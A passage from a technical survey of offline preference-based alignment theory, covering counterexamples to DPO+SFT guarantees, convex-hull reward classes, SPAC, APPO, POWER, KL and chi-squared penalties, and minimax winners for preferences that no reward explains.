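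The first bound comes from the second prompt, where the odds that π_r₂ gives a₂ rather than a₀ are e^(1/(2β))/n. The odds are even at β = 1/(2 log n), and a₂ is more likely than a₀ when β is smaller. The theorem of Liu and colleagues sets β = 1/√n, which is below this threshold for every n ≥ 100. With 1,000 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.072 and the theorem's β is about 0.032.

The second bound comes instead from the first prompt, where the two rewards agree. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, so the policy chooses a₀ with probability at most 2/3 and loses at least ζ/3 on that prompt. The policy for the true reward has the same loss there. Raising β therefore can't solve the first problem, since a strong penalty itself causes a loss.

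Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second bound does not rule out learning in the long run, because 0.043/log n goes to zero. But it shrinks so slowly that bringing it below 0.001 takes more than 10^18 comparisons.

### A version with one prompt

The second prompt alone shows what goes wrong at small β. With n = 10, its reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, the same as in the earlier four-response example. The true reward is (0.5, 1, 0, 0) and the rival reward is (0.5, 0, 1, 0). The figures for this version were calculated for this report and do not come from the paper.

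Ten comparisons contain twenty responses, and each response is a₁ or a₂ with probability 0.1. The probability that neither appears in the data is therefore 0.9^20, or about 12%. In that case, every informative comparison is between a₀ and a₃, and a₀ scores 0.5 higher than a₃ under both rewards.

Suppose the learner chooses the rival reward, with β = 0.1. Multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) gives weights of about 74.2, 0.05, 1,101 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 1,176, gives a₂ a probability of 0.937 and a₀ a probability of 0.063. The true reward of a₂ is zero, so the policy's value is about 0.03. Always choosing a₀ would earn 0.5, so the regret is about 0.47.

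Now add the average of the two rewards, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), to the class:

| Reward | Probabilities of a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ | Supervised loss | True value | Regret against a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.063, 0.937, 0.00004, 0.0003 | 5.08 | 0.968 | −0.468 |
| Rival | 0.063, 0.00004, 0.937, 0.0003 | 5.08 | 0.032 | 0.468 |
| Average | 0.830, 0.083, 0.083, 0.004 | 2.51 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

The supervised loss in the third column is E_ref[−log π], the imitation term with π_ref as the baseline. It is identical for the first two rewards, and a short calculation explains why. For the optimal policy of any reward r,

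E_ref[−log π_r] = E_ref[−log π_ref] + log Z_r − E_ref[r]/β.

The supervised term depends on the reward only through Z_r and the reward's average under π_ref. Replacing the true reward with the rival swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂, which changes neither quantity because π_ref gives the two responses equal probability. The supervised term penalises a policy for assigning low probability to responses that π_ref produces, and this penalty is the same for both policies, so increasing η does not favour either one.

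The average reward does better on this term because its policy stays close to the actions π_ref usually takes. It fits the labels equally well, since it also puts a₀ ahead of a₃ by 0.5. DPO+SFT therefore selects it for any η > 0, and the regret falls from about 0.47 to about 0.002. All of the remaining regret comes from the 0.4% probability that the learned policy gives a₃. The policy's L1 concentrability coefficient also falls, from 17.5 to 1.7.

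Plain DPO does not get this benefit because, without the supervised term, all three rewards have the same loss, so DPO may select the rival instead of the average. Two-step RLHF has the same problem. The repair requires both the supervised term and a reward class that contains the average.

### Where the swap breaks

The maximin objective works without the average reward in the class, because it evaluates each policy under the worse of the two original rewards. Specialising in a₁ or a₂ does badly under this objective: the policy for the true reward has a KL-penalised gain over π_ref of −0.53 under the rival reward. By symmetry, the maximin policy treats a₁ and a₂ alike, and for such policies both rewards give the same value as their average. It is therefore the policy in the last row of the table, with a worst-case gain of 0.149.

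Under the minimax objective, the policy can specialise in whichever rare response the chosen reward favours, which yields a gain of 0.407. Adding the average of the rewards to the class lowers this gain to 0.149 and closes the gap.

The convex-like condition of Ky Fan's theorem fails here because neither reward gives every policy a gain at or below the average of that policy's gains under the two rewards. The policy that always gives a₁ has a gain of 0.7 under the true reward and −0.3 under the rival. The average is 0.2, so only the rival satisfies the inequality for this policy. Only the true reward satisfies it for the policy that always gives a₂.

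The same third member must work for every policy at once. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, states Fan's theorem with a third member that can depend on the policy. Every function meets that weaker condition, because one can always pick whichever of the two rewards gives the policy the lower score. The two-reward class is therefore a counterexample to that version of the theorem. Liu and colleagues state the condition correctly.

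The saddle-point proof of Cen and colleagues fails at the same step. It uses the fact that a small move from the selected reward towards any other member of the class cannot lower the objective, but a class of two isolated rewards allows no small moves.

### How much the counterexample rules out

The proof assumes that the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the wrong reward, which affects how one should read the result. If a fair coin decided instead, the average regret over the tied datasets would be close to zero in the one-prompt version, because choosing the true reward gains as much as choosing the rival loses. The proposition concerns the probability of a bad outcome, not the average outcome, but this is enough to contradict the guarantee of Liu and colleagues, which bounds the regret with probability 1 − δ for any chosen δ.

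Changing the tie-breaking rule would not restore the guarantee. When a₁ and a₂ are absent, the data have the same distribution whether r₁ or r₂ is the true reward, so any rule picks the wrong one at least half the time in one of these two cases.

The failure can also occur without an exact tie. Suppose the rival gives a₂ a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. Its policy then has a slightly lower supervised loss than the policy for the true reward, so DPO+SFT selects the rival whenever both rare responses are absent and η > 0. The regret is still about 0.47.

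Misleading labels cause further failures in the original version. With probability 27%, exactly one of the twenty responses is rare. The label on its comparison favours the rival about 38% of the time, and the supervised term cannot counteract this. DPO+SFT therefore selects the rival because of a single label in about 10% of all datasets, without any tie-breaking. If the class also contains the average, DPO+SFT selects it instead in all of these cases once η exceeds about 0.11.

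A more serious limitation is that the problem changes with n, so the proposition does not describe a fixed problem that DPO+SFT never learns. The rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows, so the probability that they are absent from it doesn't vanish. If π_ref stayed fixed at the probabilities for n = 10 and the learner collected 100 comparisons, the chance of seeing neither rare response would be 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. The proposition does rule out a bound that depends on the comparator's coefficient and the size of the class but not on how rare other responses are. A single-policy guarantee provides such a bound, and language models have an enormous number of rare responses.

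The class is also extreme, because it contains nothing between its two members. The repair doesn't require the exact average. If the third reward is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0), which is closer to the rival, DPO+SFT still selects it when both rare responses are absent, and the regret is about 0.09, which is worse than 0.002 but better than 0.47. A large neural class may contain many intermediate rewards. The counterexample doesn't show how large the regret is for a class that is only slightly non-convex.

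Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT is insufficient to mitigate overoptimisation. The proposition supports this as a claim about guarantees for arbitrary classes, but it doesn't show that the supervised term is useless or that it fails on a typical dataset. Linear rewards, for example, are unaffected because they form a convex class. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives the guarantee of Cen and colleagues only for this linear setting.

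The maximin objective succeeds on the same problem, with the same data and the same two rewards. So does χPO, Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, which adds a χ² penalty and needs no convex class; its regret is of order 1/√n. The data therefore contain enough information to compete with a₀, and DPO+SFT fails because it chooses the reward before the policy.

### Replacing a class by its convex hull

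One response is to replace the class with its convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the class's members. If the original class contains the true reward, so does the hull, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues then applies to DPO+SFT over the hull, provided the hull is compact and has a finite covering number.

Extra averages don't automatically make the learner more cautious, because for a fixed policy the gain is linear in the reward, so its lowest value over the hull occurs at one of the original rewards. But an average can fit the data better than the rewards it comes from. Suppose one reward puts response a ahead of response b by 3, another puts b ahead by 3, and labellers are evenly split. Each reward has an average loss of about 1.55, while their average, which rates the responses equally, has a loss of 0.69. The hull can therefore contain plausible rewards that have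 no plausible original reward near them, and the learner has to guard against these too.

Replacing M rewards with their convex hull weakens the statistical guarantee by an amount that depends on M. A weighted average of M rewards has M − 1 free weights, so the log covering number of the hull at scale 1/n is roughly M log n, compared with log M for the finite class. Liu and colleagues' regret bound contains the term √(log N / n), where N is the covering number, so for the hull it becomes uninformative once M is about as large as n.

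Results on a simpler problem suggest that the true cost is smaller. Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, studied regression with bounded outcomes and squared error. The learner has M candidate functions and tries to predict nearly as well as their best weighted average. The smallest excess error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants,

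- M/n, if M ≤ √n;
- √(log(eM/√n)/n), if M > √n.

Simply choosing the weighted average with the lowest error on the data achieves this rate. Lecué, in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, considered the easier task of matching the best single candidate. There the optimal rate is (log M)/n or √((log M)/n), depending on how strongly convex the loss function is. With a million observations, and constants left out, the faster of these rates compares with the rate for the hull as follows:

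| Number of candidates M | Best single candidate, (log M)/n | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000007 | 0.000002 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.000014 | 0.0028 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000028 | 0.0047 |

Replacing two rewards with their convex hull adds almost no error. With a million rewards, it makes the squared error about 200 times as large, but the error then grows very slowly with M. If the same rates hold for rewards, the regret bound grows with the square root of the squared error, so it becomes about 14 times as large. When M exceeds √n, the squared error also falls more slowly with n, roughly like 1/√n. The regret bound then falls roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving it requires about 16 times as many comparisons instead of 4.

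It is uncertain whether the rates carry over. *Localized Gaussian width of M-convex hulls* (2017) extends the rate for weighted averages to density estimation, where the learner estimates a probability distribution from samples. That is closer to fitting preferences, but the error is the squared difference between densities, not the Bradley-Terry likelihood. These rates also allow the best function to be any average of the M candidates, so a learner may be able to do better if the true reward is one of the candidates.

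Computation is a harder obstacle for language models. Even with a short list of explicit reward models, where the minimax objective is convex in the weights, finding the best weights is difficult because the objective contains log Z_r, which requires a sum over all possible responses. Estimating Z_r from samples of π_ref works badly when β is small. For the rival reward in the example, a₂ contributes 94% of Z_r but makes up only 5% of the samples.

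DPO+SFT avoids summing over all responses because a language model's probabilities already add up to one. The optimal policy for an average of rewards is a normalised geometric average of the original policies, and normalising over whole responses requires that sum. Normalising after each token takes little compute but generally produces a different policy, because the normalising factor at each step depends on the preceding text.

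One could instead keep the explicit rewards and train the policy with reinforcement learning against whichever reward currently gives it the lowest score. This approximates the maximin objective directly, so the class doesn't have to be convex. However, all M reward models then have to score each sampled response, and the method gives up the simple training loss that was the reason for making the class convex.

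Even this is impossible for the class of all networks with a given architecture, because nobody can list its members. Training a wider network doesn't solve the problem either, because the convex hull contains averages of any number of networks, and no fixed width is sure to represent them all.

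## Other algorithms for general classes, and what they assume instead

A learner can choose the policy first and the reward second without solving the whole maximin problem at once. In each round, it finds the worst reward for its current policy and moves the policy a small step towards the responses that this reward favours. After many rounds, the policy reflects the sum of these rewards, which has the same effect as their average, so the reward class doesn't have to contain the average.

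### SPAC: repeated play against the worst reward

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm called SPAC. It starts from a policy π₁, normally the supervised model, and runs T rounds of three steps.

1. Draw one new response from the current policy π_t for each prompt in the dataset.
2. Pick the reward r_t in R that minimises G_r(π_t) + λℓ(r), using the new responses to estimate the gain. This reward is the "critic" of the title.
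3. Update the policy: π_{t+1}(a|x) is proportional to π_t(a|x) · exp(r_t(x,a)/τ), where a larger τ means smaller steps.

The final policy picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. The new responses need no labels, so the method still learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

SPAC succeeds on the two-reward class on which DPO+SFT failed. In the one-prompt version, suppose again that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data and that the learner breaks ties in favour of the rival. The first update raises the probability of a₂. The policy's gain is now lower under the true reward than under the rival, so the learner picks the true reward next, and the second update raises that of a₁ by the same factor. Every two rounds the policy balances a₁ and a₂ again, as if the average reward had been in the class. With τ = 10 and 100 rounds, the regret against a₀ is about 0.05, nearly all of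 it from the early rounds, compared with 0.47 for DPO+SFT.

The proof splits the regret of each π_t into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π_t) = [G*(π*) − G_{r_t}(π*)] + [G_{r_t}(π*) − G_{r_t}(π_t)] + [G_{r_t}(π_t) − G*(π_t)].

Since r* was also available in step 2, the last bracket is at most λ(ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r_t)). If r_t fits the labels poorly, this bracket is negative and offsets the loss in the first bracket, by the same trade-off as in Liu and colleagues' proof. The middle bracket can be large in a single round, but a standard result on exponential updates bounds its average over T rounds for any sequence of rewards. No step swaps a maximum with a minimum, so R can have any shape.

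Up to constants, the regret is at most

C_S · κ · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R_max · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R_max · √(KL(π* ‖ π₁)/T),

where R_max bounds the absolute value of the rewards. The coefficient C_S resembles the one in FREEHAND's guarantee, except that it compares root-mean-square errors under the comparator and under the data. It is never larger than the comparator's largest density ratio.

Because of the last term, reaching a regret of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the comparator is best-of-16, whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. With the constants in the paper's proof, bringing this term below 0.1 takes about 1,500 rounds, and each round requires training a language model. After three rounds the term is about 2.2, which exceeds the largest possible regret.

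### The realizability condition in SPAC

Step 3 requires a sum over all responses, which Ji and colleagues avoid by using the same substitution as in DPO. They write the reward as r_t = τ log(π_{t+1}/π_t) plus a function of the prompt, and search over policies directly. The resulting loss includes the DPO loss, with π_t in place of π_ref, and a term that lowers the probability of the newly sampled responses and raises that of baseline responses from the dataset.

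This substitution changes what realizability requires. The reward class is the set of all τ log(π/π_t) with π in Π, so it changes every round as π_t does. For the class to contain r* in every round, Π must contain the policy proportional to π_t · exp(r*/τ) for every π_t that training reaches. DPO requires only one such policy, the one with π_ref in place of π_t.

Each round adds another reward to the exponent, so Π must also contain the policies for sums of up to T rewards from the original class if every reward in that class is to remain available in each round. In the two-reward example, these include the balanced policy, which is optimal for the average reward. SPAC therefore avoids convexity when it uses explicit rewards and exact updates, but the version for language models imposes a similar requirement on the policy class. Log-linear policies with unrestricted weights satisfy this requirement,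 while a network of fixed size may not.

The condition also affects the sample size. Ji and colleagues treat log|Π| and log|R| as equal up to a constant factor, but log|Π| can be as large as T · log|R| when each policy depends on T rewards. With T of order 1/ε², the learner may then need about 1/ε⁴ prompts, which need no labels, to estimate the gains accurately. Drawing fresh prompts in every round would avoid the larger logarithm, but the total number of prompts would be of the same order.

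Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The theorem requires a λ of order √n, which made training unstable, so they set λ = 1 and passed the gain term through a log-sigmoid function. This changes the objective, because the term is no longer linear in the reward. They also evaluated the latest policy instead of the random mixture. The theorem doesn't apply to this modified method, but the results are encouraging. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 60.1 to 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO, in runs with a single random seed.

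### APPO: problems with many steps

In robotics, labellers compare whole trajectories, and how the environment responds to actions is often unknown. FREEHAND handles this case by searching for the worst reward and the worst model of the environment together. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) introduces APPO, which replaces that search with repeated play. APPO uses M labelled pairs of trajectories and N unlabelled pairs, all from a policy μ.

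It first fits a reward r̂ and a model of the environment by maximum likelihood. In each round it then chooses a value function f, which predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a situation and following π_t afterwards. This f minimises the estimated gain of π_t over μ, plus λ times the average absolute difference, over pairs of trajectories, between the reward gap implied by f and the gap under r̂. The policy update is π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(ηf), with step size η, and the output is again the average of the policies over all rounds.

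APPO searches over value functions f instead of rewards, so it doesn't have to run π_t in the environment. The performance difference lemma expresses the gain of π_t over μ as a sum over the states in μ's data. Each term is the average of f over π_t's actions minus f at the action μ took. APPO gets the reward by subtracting the predicted value of the next state from f.

APPO's guarantee requires μ to cover the optimal policy's whole trajectories, with a density ratio of at most C_TR. It also requires λ to exceed C_TR, so the learner has to know an upper bound on this coverage coefficient. Under this condition, any reward that underrates the optimal policy relative to r̂ incurs a penalty at least as large as the shortfall.

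Kang and Oh assume, instead of convexity, that the value class contains the value function of every policy under every reward in R. In a one-step problem, the value of an action is its reward, so the value class only needs to contain R. The assumption is much stronger when each token is a step, because the class must then represent, for every policy and every unfinished response, the average reward of that policy's completions.

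For a regret of ε, APPO needs about 1/ε² rounds and about 1/ε² labelled pairs, the same order of labelled pairs as FREEHAND. It needs about 1/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND, because each policy depends on the value functions from all earlier rounds. This number also grows as H⁵, where H is the number of steps. For 200 tokens, H⁵ is about 3 × 10¹¹, so the bound is not informative for text.

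Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because deep learning routinely handles the two kinds of optimisation problem it involves, but their theorem assumes an exact minimiser of a nonconvex problem. Their practical version also replaces the environment model with the next situation observed in the data, and adds several stabilising techniques. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each. Its average rank among five methods was 2.1, just ahead of 2.3 for a standard method that trains on a fitted reward, but results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where the standard method almost always failed. On a sweeping task, it succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 87% for the standard method.

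### POWER still needs the swap

Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER, from *Sail into the Headwind*, is guaranteed to compete with the best policy the data cover, for general reward classes. It uses a maximin objective and replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, which rewards varied answers. The derivation of its training loss, like that of DPO+SFT, uses Fan's theorem to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum.

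The two-reward class showed that the paper's version of the theorem is too weak, and changing the penalty doesn't fix it. When all weights are equal, the entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. π_ref was the uniform policy in the earlier example with two responses and rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the gap between the two orders remains. POWER's one-step training loss therefore needs a convex or convex-like reward class, as DPO+SFT does.

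### A convex class and a strongly convex penalty

Several other guarantees rely on a strongly convex penalty, which is a function that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. This is unrelated to convexity of the reward class, which restricts a whole set of functions. The learner chooses the penalty, so it can make it strongly convex whatever the network's architecture.

PRO-RL, the multi-step algorithm of Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), searches for the density ratio w of a good policy by maximising an objective over w and minimising it over value functions v. The objective subtracts α times the average of a strongly convex function of w, which prevents very different density ratios from all coming close to the maximum. If a ratio's objective falls short of the maximum by g, its mean squared distance from the best ratio is at most about 2g/α, so solving the problem approximately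 yields approximately the right policy.

PRO-RL doesn't need convex classes either, as long as they contain the density ratio w* and the value function v* that solve the exact problem. This pair is a saddle point, meaning that neither side can improve by changing only its own choice, and it remains one when both sides choose from smaller sets that still include w* and v*. This argument doesn't work for DPO+SFT, because the reward at its saddle point depends on the sample. That reward may be an average of rewards that the comparisons can't distinguish, and assuming that the class contains r* doesn't guarantee that it contains this average.

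### Fast rates for the KL-regularised objective

Strong convexity can also improve the rate for regret measured in the regularised value J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which the policy π*_β maximises. Earlier pessimistic methods needed about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of this maximum. Another method needed only 1/ε but required coverage of every policy. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) achieved 1/ε with coverage of π*_β alone.

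Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares and subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each response. The penalty is proportional to the largest relative disagreement between functions in the reward class on that response, which also defines the coverage coefficient for nonlinear classes described earlier. The learned policy is the optimal regularised policy for the penalised estimate r̂.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum. By the identity behind the formula for π_r, a policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*_β), which grows with the square of a small deviation from π*_β. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, and β = 1. If the estimated reward is 0.1 higher for one of them, the learned policy picks it 52.5% of the time and has a regret of about 0.00125. With an error of 0.01, the regret is about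 a hundredth of that. Squared reward errors shrink like 1/n, so the regret can too.

In general, the regret is at most (1/β) · E[(r̂ − r*)²], where the average is over the responses of an intermediate policy, the optimal one for some reward between r* and r̂. Nobody knows which intermediate policy this is, so earlier work asked the data to cover all of them. Pessimism removes the need. Since r̂ never exceeds r*, moving from r* towards r̂ lowers the reward most where the error is largest, and the policy shifts away from those responses. The average squared error therefore only falls along the way, and its largest value is the one under π*_β:

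regret in J_β ≤ (1/β) · E_{π*_β}[(r̂ − r*)²].

This gives a sample size of order D² · log N/(βε), where N is the covering number of the reward class and D² is the disagreement-based coverage coefficient of π*_β. The reward class only has to contain r* and have a moderate covering number. Zhao and colleagues also prove that for any coefficient C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), some problem with an L∞ coefficient of at most C needs at least about C · log N · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} samples when ε is small. A later study, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), also describes single-policy concentrability as necessary and sufficient for this problem.

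"Single-policy" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier guarantees. The data must cover π*_β itself, so a slightly worse comparator with better coverage cannot take its place. The algorithm also cannot be run as analysed with a neural reward. Its penalty has a formula when rewards are linear, but with a network, computing it requires searching for the two rewards that disagree most about each response. The paper refers to heuristics for this search.

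The main analysis uses observed rewards, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to comparisons with the same dependence on ε. Suppose labellers protect their privacy by flipping each label with probability 1/(1 + e^q), a standard method in which a smaller q gives more privacy. The difference in winning probabilities seen in the labels is then multiplied by (e^q − 1)/(e^q + 1). The argument suggests that at q = 1 the learner would need roughly 4.7 times as many comparisons, but the number would still grow like 1/ε.

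### Why plain reward is still slow

A regret of ε in the regularised value does not mean a regret of ε in J, because π*_β is not the policy with the highest reward. For any comparator π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

The last term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The learner can reduce it only by lowering β, but that increases the fast-rate term, which scales as 1/β. With A = D² · log N and K = KL(π* ‖ π_ref), the bound is of order A/(βn) + βK. This is smallest at β = √(A/(nK)), where it equals 2√(AK/n), so the rate is again 1/√n.

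With A = 100 and K = 2, reaching a regularised regret of 0.01 at β = 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples, leaving out constants. But the bound on the regret in plain reward is then 0.21, nearly all of it from the penalty. To lower this bound to 0.01, the learner must reduce β to 0.0025 and use about 8 million samples. Even this assumes that D² stays the same, but π*_β moves further from π_ref as β falls, so the data may cover it less well.

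A better analysis cannot remove this slowdown, because the lower bound for plain reward is of order 1/ε². The regularised problem becomes just as slow when β falls below about ε. The fast rate is therefore useful to a developer who wants a policy near π_ref for its own sake, for example to keep answers varied. If the developer uses the penalty only to avoid errors in the reward, the relevant rate is the one for J.

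### Stronger and weaker penalties

Under a KL penalty, a reward error multiplies the odds of a response. The factor is about 150 in the earlier example, where β = 0.1 and the error is 0.5. Under the χ²-divergence, the density ratio is linear in the reward wherever the ratio is positive, so the same error adds about 5 to the ratio.

This difference removes the coverage condition from the regularised problem. For penalties that average a strongly convex function of the density ratio, as the χ²-divergence does, Zhao and colleagues prove that the regularised regret is at most of order E_ref[e²]/β, where e is the reward error. This is the error on the data themselves, so the learner needs neither pessimism nor coverage of any particular policy. (The KL penalty averages u log u, where u is the density ratio. This function flattens out as u grows, so it isn't strongly convex over all ratios, even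 though the KL divergence is strongly convex as a function of the policy.)

The regret bound for plain reward depends on coverage again, because the last term of the conversion becomes β · D_χ²(π* ‖ π_ref), which is a rescaled L1 coefficient. Choosing the best β gives a regret of order √(C^{π*} · E_ref[e²]), the single-policy bound from the pessimistic argument. The strongly convex penalty therefore has the same effect as pessimism for a reward class of any shape, which is also why χPO doesn't need a convex class.

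Zhao and colleagues checked these rates in simulations with two actions, averaged over 100 runs. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n under both the KL and χ² penalties, but depended on coverage only under the KL penalty. Larger simulations with linear rewards and a test on images of handwritten digits showed a similar difference. None of the experiments involved a language model.

The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two policies in the usual KL penalty. Up to a constant, it is the supervised term in DPO+SFT when π_ref is the baseline. It penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that π_ref gives, but does little to stop it from giving high probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of about 0.9, however rarely π_ref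 gives it. Under the usual KL penalty, that probability goes to zero as the response becomes rarer under π_ref.

The proof for the usual penalty fails here because the average squared error can rise as well as fall between r* and r̂. Zhao and colleagues use a different argument in their 2026 paper on the forward penalty. Let π* be the optimal policy under the forward penalty, let g = r* − r̂, which is nonnegative because of pessimism, and let y = 1 − π̂/π*.

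1. The regret equals β · E_ref[−y − log(1 − y)].
2. The regret is also at most E_{π*}[g · y], because π̂ is the best policy for r̂.
3. For any z ≥ 0, the product zy is at most −y − log(1 − y) + z²/2. Setting z = 2gπ*/(βπ_ref) and averaging over π_ref turns step 2 into 2 · regret ≤ regret + (β/2) · E_ref[z²].

Subtracting the regret from both sides leaves

regret ≤ (2/β) · E_ref[(π*/π_ref)² · g²].

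The right-hand side depends only on the coverage of π*, and the sample size is of order C∞^{π*} · D² · log N/(βε). An earlier analysis of this penalty required about 1/ε² samples and coverage of every policy in a neighbourhood of π_ref. The new lower bounds match the dependence on ε and β, but it is unknown whether the product of two coverage coefficients is necessary. As with the usual penalty, the rate returns to 1/ε² when regularisation is weak. Zhao and colleagues leave multi-step problems and reward classes that don't contain r* to future work.

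### What each method assumes

In most of these papers, "general function approximation" describes the reward class or the value class. The policy can be any distribution, or at least any distribution that the updates produce. SPAC's training loss is the exception because it searches over policies that a network can represent. The realizability condition is hardest to justify for this version.

| Method | What the data must cover | What replaces a convex reward class | Samples for a regret of ε | Can it run as analysed? |
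|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | The comparator | A policy class that contains every policy the updates need | 1/ε² comparisons and 1/ε² rounds, perhaps 1/ε⁴ prompts | Not with language models: too many rounds |
| APPO | The optimal policy's whole trajectories | A value class that contains the values of every policy | 1/ε² labelled and 1/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs | No: exact minimisation of a nonconvex loss |
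| POWER | The comparator | Nothing | 1/ε² | Only if the reward class is convex or convex-like |
| KL penalty with pessimism | π*_β | A low reward estimate for every response | 1/(βε), for regularised regret | Yes for linear rewards, no for networks |
| χ² penalty | Nothing for regularised regret, the comparator for plain reward | A strongly convex penalty | 1/(βε), for regularised regret | Only if the policy can be any distribution |
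| Forward KL penalty with pessimism | The optimal regularised policy | A low reward estimate for every response | 1/(βε), for regularised regret | Yes for linear rewards, no for networks |

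## When covering one policy is not enough

The single-policy guarantees discussed so far assume that labels follow a reward. Without a reward, covering the best policy is not enough, whatever policy class the learner uses. A separate problem arises in tasks with many steps when people compare only whole attempts. Data that cover a good policy at each step separately may then not be enough to show that the policy is good.

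### Preferences that no reward explains

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a usually beats c. A general preference model does not require this. It assigns each pair a probability P(a beats b | x) and requires only that P(a beats b | x) + P(b beats a | x) = 1. The margin ℓ(a,b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1 is 1 if a always wins, 0 if each wins half the time, and −1 if a always loses.

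Such a model allows cycles, which can arise even if each labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two thirds of the time. No reward can score a above b, b above c, and c above a.

Since no answer in the cycle is best, Huang and colleagues aim for the minimax winner, the policy whose worst margin against any rival is as high as possible:

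π_MW = the π in Π that maximises min over π′ in Π of ℓ(π, π′),

where ℓ(π, π′) is the average margin when each policy answers the same prompt. In the cycle, the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time, and it ties with every rival. The duality gap measures how far a policy falls short of this:

DG(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π) − min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

Swapping the two policies flips the sign of the margin, so the gap is twice the largest margin by which any rival beats π. The policy that always answers a has a gap of 2/3, because c beats it by a margin of 1/3. The strongest rival of a policy with gap g beats it with probability 1/2 + g/4.

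If a reward exists, the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward is a minimax winner. Otherwise, the winner may have to be a mixture. If a class contains only three policies, one that always gives a, one that always gives b and one that always gives c, every policy in it has a gap of at least 2/3.

### Why the data must also cover the rivals

Theorem 7.1 of Huang and colleagues shows that covering a minimax winner isn't enough. There is one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a and b with probability 1/C each, gives c the rest of the time and never gives d. Comparisons among a, b and c are coin tosses. The two possible preference models differ only in how d performs:

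| Probability that d wins | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Always giving a is a minimax winner under model 1, where a ties with everything, and always giving b is one under model 2. Both policies have an L∞ coefficient of C, which is 2 in the theorem. Even if the learner is told that one of these two models is correct, the data can't show which, because d never appears and every label is equally likely to go either way under both models. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the theorem gives an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 under one of the models.

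The construction in fact gives a lower bound of 1/2 on the gap. Under model 2, d beats a policy π by a margin of π(a) + π(c), so the gap is at least twice that. Under model 1, d beats π by π(b) − π(c) and c beats π by π(d), so the gap is at least the sum of these margins. Adding the two bounds gives 1 + π(a), so the gap is at least 1/2 under at least one model. A gap of 1/2 means some rival beats π 62.5% of the time.

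This could not happen if the preferences came from a reward. A tie between a and b would then mean that they have the same reward and do equally well against d, so the learner could choose either. Without a reward, the results among a, b and c don't determine how any of them does against d, so the data may cover the winner perfectly and still not be enough to identify it.

Enlarging or changing the policy class does not help, because the proof allows the learner to output any distribution over the four responses. Adding averages of the two preference models to the model class does not help either, because the data are the same under both models.

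### Unilateral concentrability

The theorem adapts a result from Cui and Du (2022), *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, about games in which one player tries to raise a reward and the other tries to lower it. A learner uses recorded play to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy.

Their counterexample has two actions per player. The payoffs to the first player are:

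| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the unknown payoff is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The data contain both pairs and (a₁, b₂), but never (a₂, b₁), so the learner cannot tell the two games apart. Any pair of strategies has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of them.

To confirm an equilibrium, the learner must know what each player would get by deviating from it, and in both games the missing pair is such a deviation. Cui and Du therefore require the data to cover every pair in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. They call this unilateral concentration and prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. Its coefficient, unilateral concentrability, is the largest density ratio over these pairs. If the game has several equilibria, the coefficient is computed for the one that makes this ratio smallest.

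Their algorithm makes a separate pessimistic estimate for each player, too low for the player maximizing the reward and too high for the player minimizing it. Its duality gap shrinks like 1/√n, but the bound also grows with the number of states and of each player's actions, so the bound is not useful for text.
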